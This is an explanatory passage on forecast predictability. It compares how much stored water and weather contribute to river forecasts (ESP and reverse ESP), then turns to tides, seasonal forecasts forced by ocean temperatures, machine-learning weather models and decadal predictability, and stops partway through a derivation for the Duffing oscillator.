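Ensemble streamflow prediction, or ESP, is a way to forecast a river from its stores alone. Californian forecasters first used it in the mid-1970s, according to Wood, Hopson and colleagues (2018), in *Using hydrologic prediction skill elasticity to quantify the benefits of s2s climate*. A forecast that starts on 25 April takes three steps:

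1. Run a hydrological model on observed weather up to 25 April. The soil moisture and snow in the model on that date are the best estimate of today's stores.
2. Copy this state and run the model forward once for each past year, using that year's weather from 25 April onwards.
3. Treat the runs as an ensemble. They all begin with the same stores, so only the weather can make them differ.

This corresponds to $T = 0$ in the horizon formula for a forced store, meaning that the forecast uses no information about the coming weather beyond its climatology.

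Wood and Lettenmaier added the opposite experiment, which they called reverse ESP. For 1990, they would take the model's water stores on 25 April of every past year and run the model forward from each with the weather that followed that date in 1990. The runs can then differ only because of their starting stores. Nobody could issue such a forecast, because it requires the future weather.

Both ensembles fit into one table of runs. Let $h_{sm}$ be the river flow from a run with the starting state of year $s$ and the weather of year $m$. A row of the table is an ESP forecast and a column is a reverse-ESP forecast. On the diagonal, the state and the weather come from the same year, and Wood and Lettenmaier used these runs as the truth. With angle brackets for an average over all pairs of years, the mean squared errors are

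$$E_{\text{ESP}} = \left\langle (h_{sm}-h_{ss})^2\right\rangle, \quad E_{\text{rev}} = \left\langle (h_{sm}-h_{mm})^2\right\rangle, \quad E_{\text{clim}} = \left\langle (h_{mm}-h_{ss})^2\right\rangle$$

$E_{\text{clim}}$ is the error of a forecast made without information about either the stores or the weather. If $E_{\text{ESP}}/E_{\text{clim}}$ is near zero, the stores determine the flow almost completely, and if it is near one, knowing the stores does not improve the forecast.

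For a linear reservoir, the ESP ratio is $1-m$ and the reverse-ESP ratio is $m$, so the two add up to one. When the storage varies equally in all seasons, $m = e^{-2t/k}$, and the weather overtakes the stores at

$$t = \frac{k}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.35\,k$$

With a memory time of 30 days, this happens after only 10 days. The ESP forecast has a correlation of 0.71 with the truth at that point, so the stores can still contribute to a forecast even when weather is found to "dominate" it.

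In more realistic models, the two ratios need not add up to one, because the same storm produces more runoff from wet soil than from dry. A ratio can exceed one, which Wood and Lettenmaier attribute to unusual pairings of stored water and weather that produce a wider range of flows than the historical years did.

### Two basins with different seasons

Wood and Lettenmaier applied the method to the upper Sacramento River above Shasta Reservoir in northern California (16,430 square kilometres) and the Rio Grande above Lobatos in southern Colorado (11,930 square kilometres). They used VIC, one of the four land models that Cosgrove and colleagues compared. They started forecasts in late January, April, July and October of each year from 1979 to 1999. Each forecast had 21 members and ran for about six months.

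Northern California gets most of its precipitation in winter. In October, after the dry summer, the soil holds little water and there is no snow. ESP forecasts from late October were about as inaccurate as climatology in every month, while reverse-ESP forecasts were nearly perfect. In the formula for $m$, this corresponds to starting storage that barely differs between years and winter rain that differs a lot.

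The stores became more important as snow and soil water built up over the winter. For forecasts made as the wet season gave way to the dry one, knowing how much water was stored gave skill for up to five months. By October the stores no longer contributed, and the autumn rain controlled the flow again.

The Rio Grande basin lies much higher, at 2,870 metres on average, and also gets rain in late summer. There, stored water mattered more to the forecast than the weather for up to four months from late October, the opposite of the Californian result for the same date. Although the basin's soil moisture and snow are also low in October, late-summer rain makes soil moisture differ between years, and the snow season starts early. Most of the precipitation in the following months stays on the ground as snow, so it adds little to the river's variation until spring. Because the flow is small at that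 time of year, this skill is less useful to water managers than a good forecast of the spring melt.

From late January, the weather mattered more than stored water because it determined when the melt began, between February and April. By late April the melt was under way and stored water mattered more again, until summer rain became the main influence. Stored water dominated for shorter periods than in California.

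### The balance across the United States and in a monsoon climate

Shukla and Lettenmaier (2011), in *Seasonal hydrologic prediction in the United States*, extended the comparison to 48 regions covering the contiguous United States. They ran VIC from the first day of every month from 1971 to 2003 and divided the root-mean-square error of ESP by that of reverse ESP. A ratio below one means knowing the stored water reduces forecast error more than knowing the weather does.

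For soil moisture in the first month, the ratio was below one almost everywhere and in every season. For runoff, the result depended much more on the region:

| Region | When the stores outweighed the weather for runoff |
|---|---|
| Mountain West and Pacific coast | Up to 6 months ahead from spring and summer starts; weather mostly dominated in autumn and winter |
| Great Lakes and upper Mississippi | Mainly from winter and early spring starts |
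| Northeast and most of the Southeast | At most the first 2 months |
| Tennessee, lower Mississippi and part of the Gulf coast | Never |

The runoff figures are totals since the start of the forecast, so a "six-month" result includes the first month, which is easy to predict. The soil moisture figures are for each month separately, so they are more impressive. In parts of the West, stored water still mattered more than the weather for soil moisture in the sixth month of forecasts that started in summer.

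Much of this pattern follows from a simple ratio that Mahanama and colleagues had proposed,

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_P}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the water in soil and snow at the start, and $\sigma_P$ is that of the total precipitation during the forecast. Suppose that on 1 April the stores vary by 100 mm between years and the next three months' precipitation by 50 mm, so that $\kappa = 2$. If every millimetre of either contributed equally to runoff, the stores would account for $\kappa^2/(1+\kappa^2)$, or 80%, of the variance. In October, with 20 mm for the stores and 150 mm for the coming winter, they would account for less than 2%.

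Under the same assumption, the error of reverse ESP divided by that of ESP would equal $\kappa$. Shukla and Lettenmaier found that this ratio rose with $\kappa$ at lead times of one, three and six months, though with a lot of scatter. Some scatter is expected because $\kappa$ leaves out evaporation and the time water takes to drain.

A basin can have a long memory without snow. *Attribution of hydrologic forecast uncertainty within scalable forecast windows* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2014) tested forecasts for the upper Hanjiang in China, a rain-fed tributary basin of the Yangtze that covers 95,200 square kilometres. About 80% of its runoff comes between May and October. The team forecast total flow over periods of 7 to 183 days from two dates, again using model runs as the truth.

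For forecasts starting on 1 February, in the dry season, the correlation between ESP and the truth was 0.99 for the first week's flow and fell below 0.5 only for periods longer than 90 days. For forecasts starting on 1 July, it was 0.70 for the first week and 0.46 for 30 days. Yang and colleagues suggest that a dry basin keeps its anomaly until rain makes up the deficit, as in the spin-up tests, whereas heavy summer storms quickly erase differences.

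Yang and colleagues conclude that the stores dominate for up to 90 days in the dry season and 30 days in the wet season. The 30-day figure is generous. If the stores' share of the variance is roughly the square of the correlation, they accounted for about half of the variance in the first week of July and only a fifth over 30 days. Yang and colleagues judged dominance from the pattern of stripes in the table of runs, which is a less strict test than comparing errors.

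### Skill elasticity

ESP and reverse ESP compare perfect knowledge with none, but a water agency can only partly improve its knowledge, for example with more snow sensors or a slightly better seasonal weather forecast. Skill elasticity measures the benefit of such improvements. It is the gain in river forecast skill, in percentage points, for each percentage point gained in knowledge of the stored water or of the weather.

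Researchers estimated it for 424 US watersheds in *Quantifying streamflow forecast skill elasticity to initial condition and climate prediction skill* (2016). They mixed the true starting state with states from past years, giving the past years a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and did the same for the future weather. Arnal, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *An Efficient Approach for Estimating Streamflow Forecast Skill Elasticity*, describe the details. Knowledge of each source, as a percentage of its normal variance, is

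$$q = 100\,(1-w^2)$$

so a half-and-half mixture counts as 75% knowledge. Nine weights for the stores and nine for the weather gave 81 combinations, each of which required its own set of forecasts for 1981 to 2010.

Arnal and colleagues then calculated the elasticity for the stores as

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{stores}} = \frac{R^2(75\%) - R^2(19\%)}{0.75-0.19}$$

where $R^2$ is the squared correlation between forecast and true flow at each level of knowledge about the stores. They averaged this over three levels of knowledge about the weather. If $R^2$ rises from 0.30 to 0.72, for example, the elasticity is 0.75, and a snow survey that improves knowledge of the stores by 10 points should raise $R^2$ by about 0.075.

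Wood and colleagues showed in 2018 how the influence of stored water and weather differed between two watersheds. In a humid eastern basin without snow, three-month forecasts depended on both throughout the year. In a snowy western basin, forecasts for December to February depended mainly on stored water, as in the upper Rio Grande, while forecasts for the melt season depended strongly on the weather. One-month forecasts depended more on stored water than six-month forecasts did.

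The 2016 paper also found that an improvement in climate forecasts can produce a larger gain in the skill of river forecasts. This could not happen in a linear reservoir with well-calibrated forecasts, where the elasticities are $m$ for the stores and $1-m$ for the weather. The amplification must come from interactions between stores and weather, or from the way the experiment measured skill. The choice of score can affect the result, since Arnal and colleagues got lower elasticities for the Crystal River in Colorado on several start dates when they replaced $R^2$ with the mean absolute error or the CRPS.

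The main purpose of their paper was to reduce the amount of computation needed. Their best method, end point blending, needs only the runs for the four extreme cases: perfect knowledge of both sources, ESP, reverse ESP and climatology. To imitate an intermediate case, it draws 100 members from these four ensembles in suitable proportions. With a weight of 0.25 for past stores and 0.5 for past weather, 37.5% of the members come from the perfect forecast, 37.5% from ESP, 12.5% from reverse ESP and 12.5% from climatology.

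In 18 test catchments, this gave almost the same elasticities as the full set of 81 experiments. It failed for reliability (how closely forecast probabilities match actual frequencies), but the full method's values for reliability were also erratic and sometimes negative. For three-month forecasts on the Crystal River, better knowledge of the stores would help most in every month except February, March and September, when better weather forecasts would help more. The February and March results resemble those for the Rio Grande, where late-winter weather determines when the melt begins.

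### Memory times of soil, snow and groundwater

The usual way to estimate a memory time is to measure how quickly the anomalies in a long record lose their correlation with earlier ones. If the correlation between anomalies a time $\tau$ apart is $\rho$, exponential decay gives

$$k = -\frac{\tau}{\ln\rho}$$

For instance, a correlation of 0.6 between soil moisture on 1 May and on 1 June implies a memory time of 61 days. Random measurement error lowers the correlation and makes the memory time look too short, so fitting the decay over several time gaps is better than relying on one.

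The ranges in the table are rough, and individual sites can fall outside them.

| Store | Typical memory time | Usual measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Surface soil (top 5 cm) | Days to two weeks | Microwave satellites, shallow probes |
| Root-zone soil (top metre) | One to several months | Probes at several depths, land models |
| Seasonal snow | Until the snow melts, up to half a year or more in high mountains | Snow pillows (which weigh the snow), manual surveys |
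| Groundwater | Months to years, or decades in large aquifers | Wells, dry-weather river flow, satellite gravity |

The no-change forecasts by Otero and colleagues provide a check on the root-zone figure. If soil moisture anomalies follow a normal distribution, the error of a no-change forecast relative to climatology is $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. Their scores at days 16 to 20 imply a correlation $\rho$ of 0.85 and a memory time of about 113 days. The scores at days 46 to 50 give a similar memory time, 104 days. Both memory times are probably longer than in ordinary years because of the 2022 drought.

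For groundwater, hydrologists often estimate the memory time from the river's flow. During a long dry spell, nearly all of the flow drains from storage, and in a linear reservoir it falls as $e^{-t/k}$, where $k$ is the memory time. If the flow halves in 40 days without rain, the memory time is 58 days. This method works only when there is no snowmelt, and it covers only the groundwater that feeds the river.

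Hydrological models contain similar numbers. *Hard to Beat, Not Impossible* (Sota, Mendoza and Lagos-Zuñiga, 2026) uses a model with three connected water stores for 21 catchments in the Chilean Andes. Each store releases a fixed fraction of its contents per day. The permitted fractions correspond to memory times of about 1 to 12 days for the top store, 13 to 33 days for the middle one and at least 34 days for the bottom one. A computer searches within these ranges for the best fit, so the ranges reflect what modellers consider plausible and are not measurements.

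Snow does not decay exponentially, so the date of the forecast matters more than any single memory time. A forecaster who measures the snow in early winter misses most of the season's snowfall. Waiting until spring captures nearly all of it but leaves less time to act on the forecast.

### Both ensembles assume a perfect model

ESP and reverse ESP are weak as an attribution method mainly because the same model produces both the forecasts and the values treated as truth. Errors in the model's equations and parameters therefore cancel out, but they affect every real forecast. ESP also assumes that the starting water stores are known exactly, and reverse ESP assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about them beyond climatology, which is far too pessimistic. So Shukla and Lettenmaier describe their results as an upper bound on what each source can contribute.

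A model with the wrong memory time also gives the wrong split between the effects of stored water and weather. If a real store has a memory time of 30 days and the model uses 60, weather will start to matter more than stored water after 21 days in the model, but after 10 in reality. The Sacramento model, which the 424-watershed experiment used, settled faster than VIC in the comparison by Cosgrove and colleagues, so the two models could give different values for stored water in the same place.

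Yang and colleagues showed that a perfect-model test can greatly overstate forecast skill. Their model had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.99 for monthly flow over the whole year, but high summer flows dominate that score, and for March and April alone it was about −0.6. The perfect-model test had indicated up to 90 days of skill in the dry season, yet when they compared ESP with measured flow, the forecasts for March and April, in that same season, were much worse than climatology. Those forecasts improved greatly after they recalibrated the model on low flows, which showed that the stores had contained useful information but the original parameters had converted it into the wrong flow.

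Idealised tests may partly predict how well a model forecasts real rivers. *Global analysis of seasonal streamflow predictability using an ensemble prediction system* (2013) compared theoretical skill, from idealised tests, with actual skill, against real rivers, for two-month flow forecasts in 6,192 small catchments. Most of the skill came from the catchments' initial state, and the researchers could estimate the actual skill from the theoretical skill and the model's performance.

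Narváez-Campo and Ardilouze (2025), in *Skilful seasonal streamflow forecasting using a fully coupled global climate model*, tested the attribution against measured flow at more than 1,000 gauges, about 82% of them in North America. They compared ESP with the seasonal forecast system of the French weather service, Météo-France. That system simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and rivers together. They then ran it again with better starting values for soil moisture. The forecasts started on 1 May and 1 November of each year from 1993 to 2017 and were scored on average flow in June to August and December to February, respectively.

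In summer, correcting the soil moisture improved the forecasts substantially, while replacing past weather with forecast weather made little difference overall. In winter, the forecast weather helped most, moving the median correlation in North America 45% of the way from its ESP value to a perfect 1. Adding the corrected soil moisture reduced this to 38%, making winter forecasts slightly worse, especially in the far north. Narváez-Campo and Ardilouze suspect that correcting the soil's moisture but not its temperature upset its balance of ice and liquid water.

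These results agree with the perfect-model studies that stored water matters most in summer and weather matters most in winter, at least for the mostly northern rivers in the sample. They are weaker evidence of how good ESP could be, because the ESP forecasts used only the older starting values. A fourth experiment that combined past weather with the better soil moisture would have shown how much of the summer improvement requires a weather forecast.

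Sota and colleagues improved the starting state of ESP. To forecast flows from September to March, the Chilean melt season, they adjusted the modelled water stores to agree with river measurements from the preceding five months. For forecasts made in May and June, before most of the winter's snow had fallen, the typical error rose or fell by less than one percentage point. For forecasts made on 1 September, the better of two adjustment methods reduced the median error by 1.8 points, and errors fell much more in a few catchments.

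The timing is consistent with the stores adding more to the forecast as the snowpack grows. The small size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the adjustment changed only the model's three underground stores, not its snow. Correcting the snow could have a larger effect in catchments where much of the summer's water is still snow on 1 September.

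## Forecasts from forcing that is known far ahead

Rain limits river forecasts because nobody can predict it for a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. Other kinds of forcing change more slowly or more regularly. Astronomers can calculate the positions of the Moon and Sun centuries ahead, ocean temperature anomalies often last for months, and greenhouse gases build up over decades. A system that responds strongly to such forcing can be predictable for months or years, even if it is chaotic.

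### Tides and storm surges

Ocean tides are the clearest example. The Moon and Sun pull on the sea at a fixed set of frequencies, and the sea responds mostly at the same frequencies. The shape of the coast and seabed determines how large each response is and how far it lags behind the pull. The tide at a gauge is therefore a sum of cosines,

$$h(t) = Z_0 + \sum_i H_i\cos(\omega_i t + \varphi_i - g_i)$$

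where $Z_0$ is the mean water level, and the frequencies $\omega_i$ and phases $\varphi_i$ come from astronomy. The amplitudes $H_i$ and lags $g_i$ are the harmonic constants of that place. Finding them does not require a model of the ocean. Each cosine can be rewritten as $A_i\cos(\omega_i t+\varphi_i) + B_i\sin(\omega_i t+\varphi_i)$, and an ordinary least-squares fit to the gauge record then gives $A_i$ and $B_i$.

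On most coasts the largest term is the Moon's twice-daily tide, which has a period of 12.42 hours, while the Sun's has a period of exactly 12 hours. The two come into step every 14.8 days, causing spring tides, and a record must be at least that long to separate them. Other pairs of terms are so close in frequency that separating them requires half a year of readings, so analysts prefer at least a year of hourly readings.

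Exact frequencies stop timing errors from building up. If the fit also had to estimate the lunar frequency and was off by one part in 10,000, the predicted high tide would be about 53 minutes off after a year and almost two hours off after two. With the astronomical frequency, a five-minute error in the lag stays at five minutes. A tide table has almost no forcing error, and the starting state of the sea doesn't matter. The remaining error is mostly parameter error, which becomes a problem when dredging, silting or sea-level rise changes the harbour.

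The same gauge also records storm surges, the rise in water level caused by weather. The sea rises about 1 cm for each hectopascal that air pressure falls, so a deep storm of 960 hPa adds about half a metre. Onshore wind over shallow water can add much more. A surge usually fades within a day or two after the wind drops, so it has little memory. With a memory time of one day and weather forecasts useful for ten days, the horizon formula for a forced store gives a horizon of 10.7 days at a correlation of 0.5.

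One water level therefore has two skill horizons, years for the tide and days for the surge. Suppose that the tide at some port has a standard deviation of 1.5 m and the surge 0.2 m. A tide table then explains 98% of the variance in water level, years in advance. In a nearly tideless sea, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m for the tide and the same surge, it explains 6%. Even at the first port, the tide table gives no warning of most floods, because they need a large surge on top of a high tide. (The two parts are not fully independent. A surge deepens shallow water, which lets the tide travel faster and can bring high water forward.)

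### The seasonal cycle

Solar heating is the only truly external forcing of the atmosphere, as Jagadish Shukla (1981) points out in *Predictability of the Tropical Atmosphere*. Its yearly cycle is as regular as the tides. Suppose a place's normal temperature ranges from 10 °C below its annual mean to 10 °C above it, and daily temperatures vary around that normal with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The seasonal cycle contributes a variance of 50 °C² and the weather contributes 16 °C². At any lead time, forecasting the normal for the date gives a mean squared error 76% lower than forecasting the annual mean.

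The same forecast has no skill when measured against climatology, which already includes the seasons, just as a tide table would have none against a reference that already included the tide. Seasonal forecasters therefore try to predict departures from the normal season, which requires a forcing that departs from its own normal cycle. The most useful is sea surface temperature, especially in the tropical Pacific, where the surface becomes unusually warm during El Niño and unusually cool during La Niña.

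### Seasonal weather above a known ocean

Two copies of a soil model that start differently converge under the same weather, but two copies of a chaotic atmosphere above the same ocean have unrelated daily weather after a few weeks. Across many copies, however, the distribution of the weather converges, and comes to depend on the ocean and the date rather than on how the copies started. For example, unusually warm water in the central Pacific makes heavy rain there more likely throughout a season, although nobody can predict which days it will fall on.

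Charney and Shukla (1981), in *Predictability of monsoons*, used this idea to explain why some regions should be easier to forecast than others. They ran a global model four times with the same surface conditions but randomly altered starting states, and compared the July averages. In mid-latitudes, the runs differed from each other about as much as real Julys do. In the monsoon regions, they differed far less. Charney and Shukla suggested that much of the remaining year-to-year variation there came from anomalies in sea-surface temperature, soil moisture and the reflectivity of the ground, which last longer than weather systems.

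This was an argument by elimination, and a model with too little tropical variability of its own would have given the same result. Shukla therefore compared runs of the same model. One control run and three runs with altered winds used normal ocean temperatures. Three more runs with altered winds used the ocean temperatures observed between the equator and 30°N in July 1972, 1973 and 1974.

In the tropics, the observed standard deviation between Julys was more than twice that of the runs with a normal ocean, so weather alone explained less than a quarter of the variance. The runs with observed ocean temperatures had a standard deviation about halfway between the two. Shukla concluded that these temperatures accounted for about half of the remaining variability. The share of variance is slightly less than half. If the standard deviation is 1 with a normal ocean and 2 in the observations, a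 value of 1.5 accounts for 42% of the difference in variance. The estimate is rough because it uses only three years, and their ocean anomalies had many features in common.

The same study found that *daily* weather is less predictable in the tropics. Errors there reached half of the climatological standard deviation in two to three days, compared with five to seven in mid-latitudes. Tropical disturbances draw their energy from condensing water vapour, so they grow fast, but they stop growing at a modest size. Errors in them saturate early and at a low level, and mostly do not affect the large-scale seasonal circulation.

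In *Predictability in the Midst of Chaos* (1998), Shukla tried a much larger change in the starting state. The winters of 1982–83 (a strong El Niño) and 1988–89 had the most contrasting tropical pressure patterns in the record. Shukla started five runs from the atmosphere of mid-December 1982 and five from that of mid-December 1988, and gave both sets the observed ocean temperatures of 1982–83. Two further sets used those of 1988–89.

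Over part of the tropical Pacific, the average rainfall in two sets of runs with the same ocean converged within one to three days, and the high-level winds converged within five to seven days. The January-to-March rainfall maps were nearly the same whichever atmosphere the runs started from. The ocean's influence also reached North America. Over the Pacific and North America, the correlation between the simulated and observed patterns of 500-hectopascal height was 0.91 in 1983 and 0.84 in 1989.

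Shukla describes the tropical atmosphere as an exception to chaos, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The curves that converged were averages over five runs and a wide stretch of ocean. Within each set, small differences between runs still grew rapidly for a few days before levelling off at a low level, so the atmosphere there still depends sensitively on its starting state. The ocean largely determines the seasonal averages, but this may hold less well in ordinary years, since Shukla chose two extreme ones.

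### When the ocean outweighs the starting state

Reichler and Roads (2003), in *The role of boundary and initial conditions for dynamical seasonal predictability*, separated the two sources of skill much as ESP and reverse ESP do for rivers. One set of forecasts had the correct atmospheric starting state but a climatological ocean. The other had a randomly chosen starting state and the observed ocean. Both sets used the same global model, with ten 107-day runs for each winter and summer over about two decades. They were compared with a third set of runs by the same model, treated as the truth, which had both the correct starting state and the observed ocean.

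The skill of the first set fell with time, while the skill of the second rose. The table gives the day the second overtook the first in predicting the pressure pattern at a single moment, rather than a monthly or seasonal average.

| Region | Start in mid-December | Start in mid-June |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics | Day 27 | Day 28 |
| Pacific and North America | Day 24 | Day 26 |
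| Southern Hemisphere outside the tropics | Day 46 | Day 28 |
| Tropics | Day 23 | Day 22 |

Three weeks is surprisingly long for the tropics, given that Shukla's runs converged within a week. A follow-up paper, *Long-range predictability in the tropics*, presents the result as a challenge to the belief that the starting state is unimportant there. The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Shukla averaged over one area of the Pacific in two extreme winters, whereas Reichler and Roads scored the pattern across the whole tropics and included ordinary years. Their result also depends on the model. When they scored forecasts against a reanalysis of the real atmosphere, the starting state seemed to matter least in the tropics. They suggest that tropical observations may be too poor, or that the model may respond to them unrealistically.

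The crossover day does not measure how good the forecasts are. In the Northern Hemisphere winter, the anomaly correlation of forecasts for a single moment settled at only about 0.1, even with ocean temperatures known exactly. It was close to 0.2 in years with a strong El Niño or La Niña.

How much skill the ocean can provide depends on the signal-to-noise ratio $s$, the size of the predictable variation divided by the size of the unpredictable variation. If the outcome is a signal plus unrelated noise, and a large ensemble predicts the signal perfectly, the correlation between forecast and outcome is

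$$R = \frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

so signal and noise of equal size give 0.71. The next table applies this formula to the ratios that Reichler and Roads found for 90-day averages in winter.

| Region | $s$, neutral years | $R$ | $s$, strong El Niño or La Niña | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Hemisphere | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Pacific and North America | 0.4 | 0.37 | 1.4 | 0.81 |
| Southern Hemisphere | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
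| Tropics | 0.7 | 0.57 | 2.3 | 0.92 |

Averaging helps because weather noise partly cancels over a season while the ocean's influence persists. In the tropics, for strong El Niño and La Niña years, $s$ was 0.9 for single moments and 2.3 for 90-day averages. The model saved its output every 12 hours, and if those 180 values had been independent, $s$ would have risen about thirteenfold. It rose much less because the atmosphere has slow variations of its own, which a 90-day average does not remove.

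Real forecasts do worse because the model is imperfect. Over the Pacific and North America, the average correlation for January to March was 0.53 when forecasts were compared with the model's own simulations and 0.33 when they were compared with the reanalysis. The real-world forecasts had no skill in four winters, all of them neutral.

### Forecasting the ocean as well

All of these experiments used ocean temperatures that a forecaster would not yet have had. Shukla's 1998 paper includes one test of how much this matters. In the summer of 1997, a model of the tropical Pacific and the atmosphere predicted the ocean temperatures for the following winter, and an atmospheric model then used them to predict the pressure pattern over the Pacific and North America. The pattern predicted six months ahead had a correlation of 0.81 with the observed pattern. With the observed ocean temperatures, the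 correlation would have been 0.93. This test covered a single winter, during one of the strongest El Niños on record, so forecasts for other winters should usually be less accurate.

If forecast and actual forcing have a correlation $\rho_F$, and the response is roughly linear, then

$$R = \rho_F\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

An accurate forecast requires predictable forcing and a response that is large relative to the noise. With $s = 2.3$ and $\rho_F = 0.8$, the correlation is 0.73. With $s = 0.4$, it cannot exceed 0.37, even with a perfect forecast of the ocean. Tides are easy to forecast because $\rho_F$ is almost 1 and, on most coasts, $s$ is large.

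A system coupled to a slower one does not necessarily have a large $s$. Vannitsem, Solé-Pomies and De Cruz (2019), in *Routes to long-term atmospheric predictability in reduced-order coupled ocean-atmosphere systems*, studied a simplified model of the ocean and atmosphere with 40 variables. When friction and heat exchange between the two were weak, the atmosphere showed no slow variation, although the ocean varied slowly. With stronger coupling, the atmosphere occasionally settled into a nearly periodic motion that was predictable for a few years. These episodes began erratically, and the researchers thought their onset would be hard to predict.

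Ocean temperature forecasts also have a skill horizon. Forecasts of monthly temperatures in parts of the tropical Pacific can have skill for up to a year (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015, *Living with the butterfly effect*). According to a National Academies account of El Niño prediction, the ocean and atmosphere together have an initial error doubling time of about six months, and the predictability comes from the initial state of the ocean. So a real seasonal forecast has to predict the ocean temperatures that an atmospheric model treats as known forcing. Predicting them is another initial-value problem, with much slower error growth.

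Machine-learning models of the atmosphere have reduced the computing needed to test different assumptions about the ocean. Antonio, Strommen and colleagues (2025), in *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, ran seasonal forecasts with GenCast, a neural network built for weather forecasts of up to about two weeks. In one version they *persisted* the ocean anomalies, meaning that they added the departure from normal at the start of the forecast to the normal seasonal cycle, which a forecaster could do in practice. The other version used ocean temperatures observed during the forecast period, so it was not a real forecast.

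SEAS5, ECMWF's seasonal system, also forecasts the ocean. It was better than the persisted version of GenCast in the tropics for air temperature and sea-level pressure. GenCast was better in some areas at higher latitudes, and its forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that strongly affects European winters, correlated more strongly with observations. The ocean matters most in the tropics, so SEAS5 would be expected to do better there if persistence becomes a poor ocean forecast after a few months.

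The GenCast forecasts with persisted ocean temperature anomalies were overconfident, while those with observed ocean temperatures gave well-calibrated probabilities for air temperature. A likely reason is that every run with persisted anomalies uses the same future ocean temperatures, so the ensemble represents uncertainty about the weather but not about the forcing.

ACE2, a network from the Allen Institute for AI, takes ocean temperatures as an input. *ACE2* (2024) reports that the network reproduces the atmosphere's response to El Niño. In 2025, Kent and colleagues at Britain's Met Office tested it as a seasonal forecaster, again with persisted anomalies in ocean temperature and sea ice. Meteorological Technology International reports that they compared it with GloSea, the Met Office's physics-based system, over 23 northern winters from 1993–94 to 2015–16. The Met Office describes ACE2's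 performance as comparable to that of existing methods, though lower.

ForecastWatch reports that ACE2 had trouble with the extreme winter of 2009–10 and attributes this to conditions outside the training data. One winter is too little evidence to distinguish that explanation from bad luck, because even a perfect forecast of the predictable signal leaves out random variation. Oliver Watt-Meyer, one of ACE2's developers, says in *Could AI help to forecast the weather three months in advance?* that such models will need to include the ocean and other parts of the climate system. Until they do, their seasonal forecasts depend on a separate ocean forecast, even if that forecast is only persistence.

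### The ocean's starting state and greenhouse gases

In a decade-long forecast, the ocean becomes part of the responding system, and the slow forcing comes from greenhouse gases and aerosols. Branstator and Teng (2010), in *Two Limits of Initial-value Decadal Predictability in a CGCM*, asked how long a forecaster learns more from the ocean's starting state than from the forcing. They ran the global climate model CCSM3 forty times with slightly different atmospheres but the same ocean state, taken from January 2000 in an earlier simulation. Greenhouse gases increased in one ensemble, while the forcing stayed at its 2000 level in another.

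They measured information by relative entropy, which compares a forecast distribution $P_x$ with a reference distribution $P_b$:

$$\mathcal{R} = \int P_x(s)\,\log_2\frac{P_x(s)}{P_b(s)}\,ds$$

where $s$ now stands for the state of the ocean. The unit is the bit, and one bit corresponds to halving the number of equally likely possibilities. For a single variable with normal distributions, the formula becomes

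$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log_2\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \log_2 e\left(\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_b^2} + \frac{(\mu_x-\mu_b)^2}{\sigma_b^2} - 1\right)\right]$$

A forecast contains 0.72 bits if it moves the mean by one standard deviation without changing the spread, and 0.46 bits if it halves the spread without moving the mean. Measures based only on the spread of an ensemble would miss the information from shifts in the mean, which made up about 70% of the total from the second year until the starting state stopped mattering.

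Branstator and Teng made two comparisons for the temperature of the top 300 metres of the ocean:

- **Initial-value information** is the difference between the forecast and the climate of the same future year.
- **Forced information** is the difference between that future climate and the climate of 1999.

Summed over the world's oceans, the forced information exceeded the initial-value information after 7 years. This took between 4 and 9 years in individual ocean basins, and about three years less in the tropics than at higher latitudes. The initial-value information stayed at or above 10 bits for almost a decade and became undetectable after about 12 years. The calculation describes the oceans with 120 numbers, so 10 bits averages less than a tenth of a bit per number.

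The crossover came at about the same time in both ensembles, though greenhouse gases rose in only one. For the first ten years, the forced warming was nearly the same in both, because the ocean was still responding to gases already in the air. A forecaster could therefore predict most of the forced change without knowing the next decade's emissions. The two ensembles clearly separated only after about year 15.

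The forced information also depends on the reference climate. Branstator and Teng found it because they compared the future with the climate of 1999. If the reference had already included the expected warming, predicting that warming would have added no information.

The exact years are less certain than they look. Separating the two kinds of information properly would have required many simulations started long before 2000, and only one was available. The researchers instead fitted a smooth curve to the ensemble from 2010 on and extended it back to 1999. This assumes that the starting state had little influence after 2010, which is close to assuming part of the answer. To check the assumption, they also started the fit in 2000 and in 2020, which made little difference in the northern mid-latitude oceans but a noticeable one in the tropical Pacific.

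These limits also depend on the variable being forecast. For sea surface temperature, which responds more to passing weather, the crossover came about one year earlier and the initial-value information disappeared about three years earlier. For air temperature near the ground, *A Framework to Determine the Limits of Achievable Skill* found that an ideal starting state could substantially improve forecasts mainly in the first two years, and only in some regions.

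Branstator and Teng claim their limits for the CCSM3 model, not for the real ocean. Branstator later compared several climate models and again found an initial-value limit of roughly a decade for the ocean, but the limit varied so much between models that many of them, and possibly all, must get the real ocean's limit wrong.

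## When the forced system is unstable or acts back on the atmosphere

A forced system stops depending on its initial state only under certain conditions, and some natural systems may not meet them. Harbour tides are predictable years ahead because the pull of the Moon and Sun is regular and the sea's response to it is stable. A driven pendulum can swing chaotically even when its forcing is just as regular.

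### Chaos under perfectly known forcing

The Duffing oscillator is a standard example. It describes a thin steel strip that can bend towards either of two magnets while a motor shakes it:

$$\ddot x + 0.3\,\dot x - x + x^3 = \gamma\cos(1.2\,t)$$

Here $x$ is the position of the strip's tip and $\gamma$ is the strength of the shaking. Without shaking, friction brings the strip to rest at one of the magnets ($x = 1$ or $x = -1$). With $\gamma = 0.2$ it swings regularly around one magnet. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it jumps irregularly between the two, and copies that start slightly differently soon jump at different times. With $\gamma = 0.65$ the motion is periodic again.

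A small difference $D$ between two copies obeys

$$\ddot D + 0.3\,\dot D + (3x^2-1)\,D = 0$$

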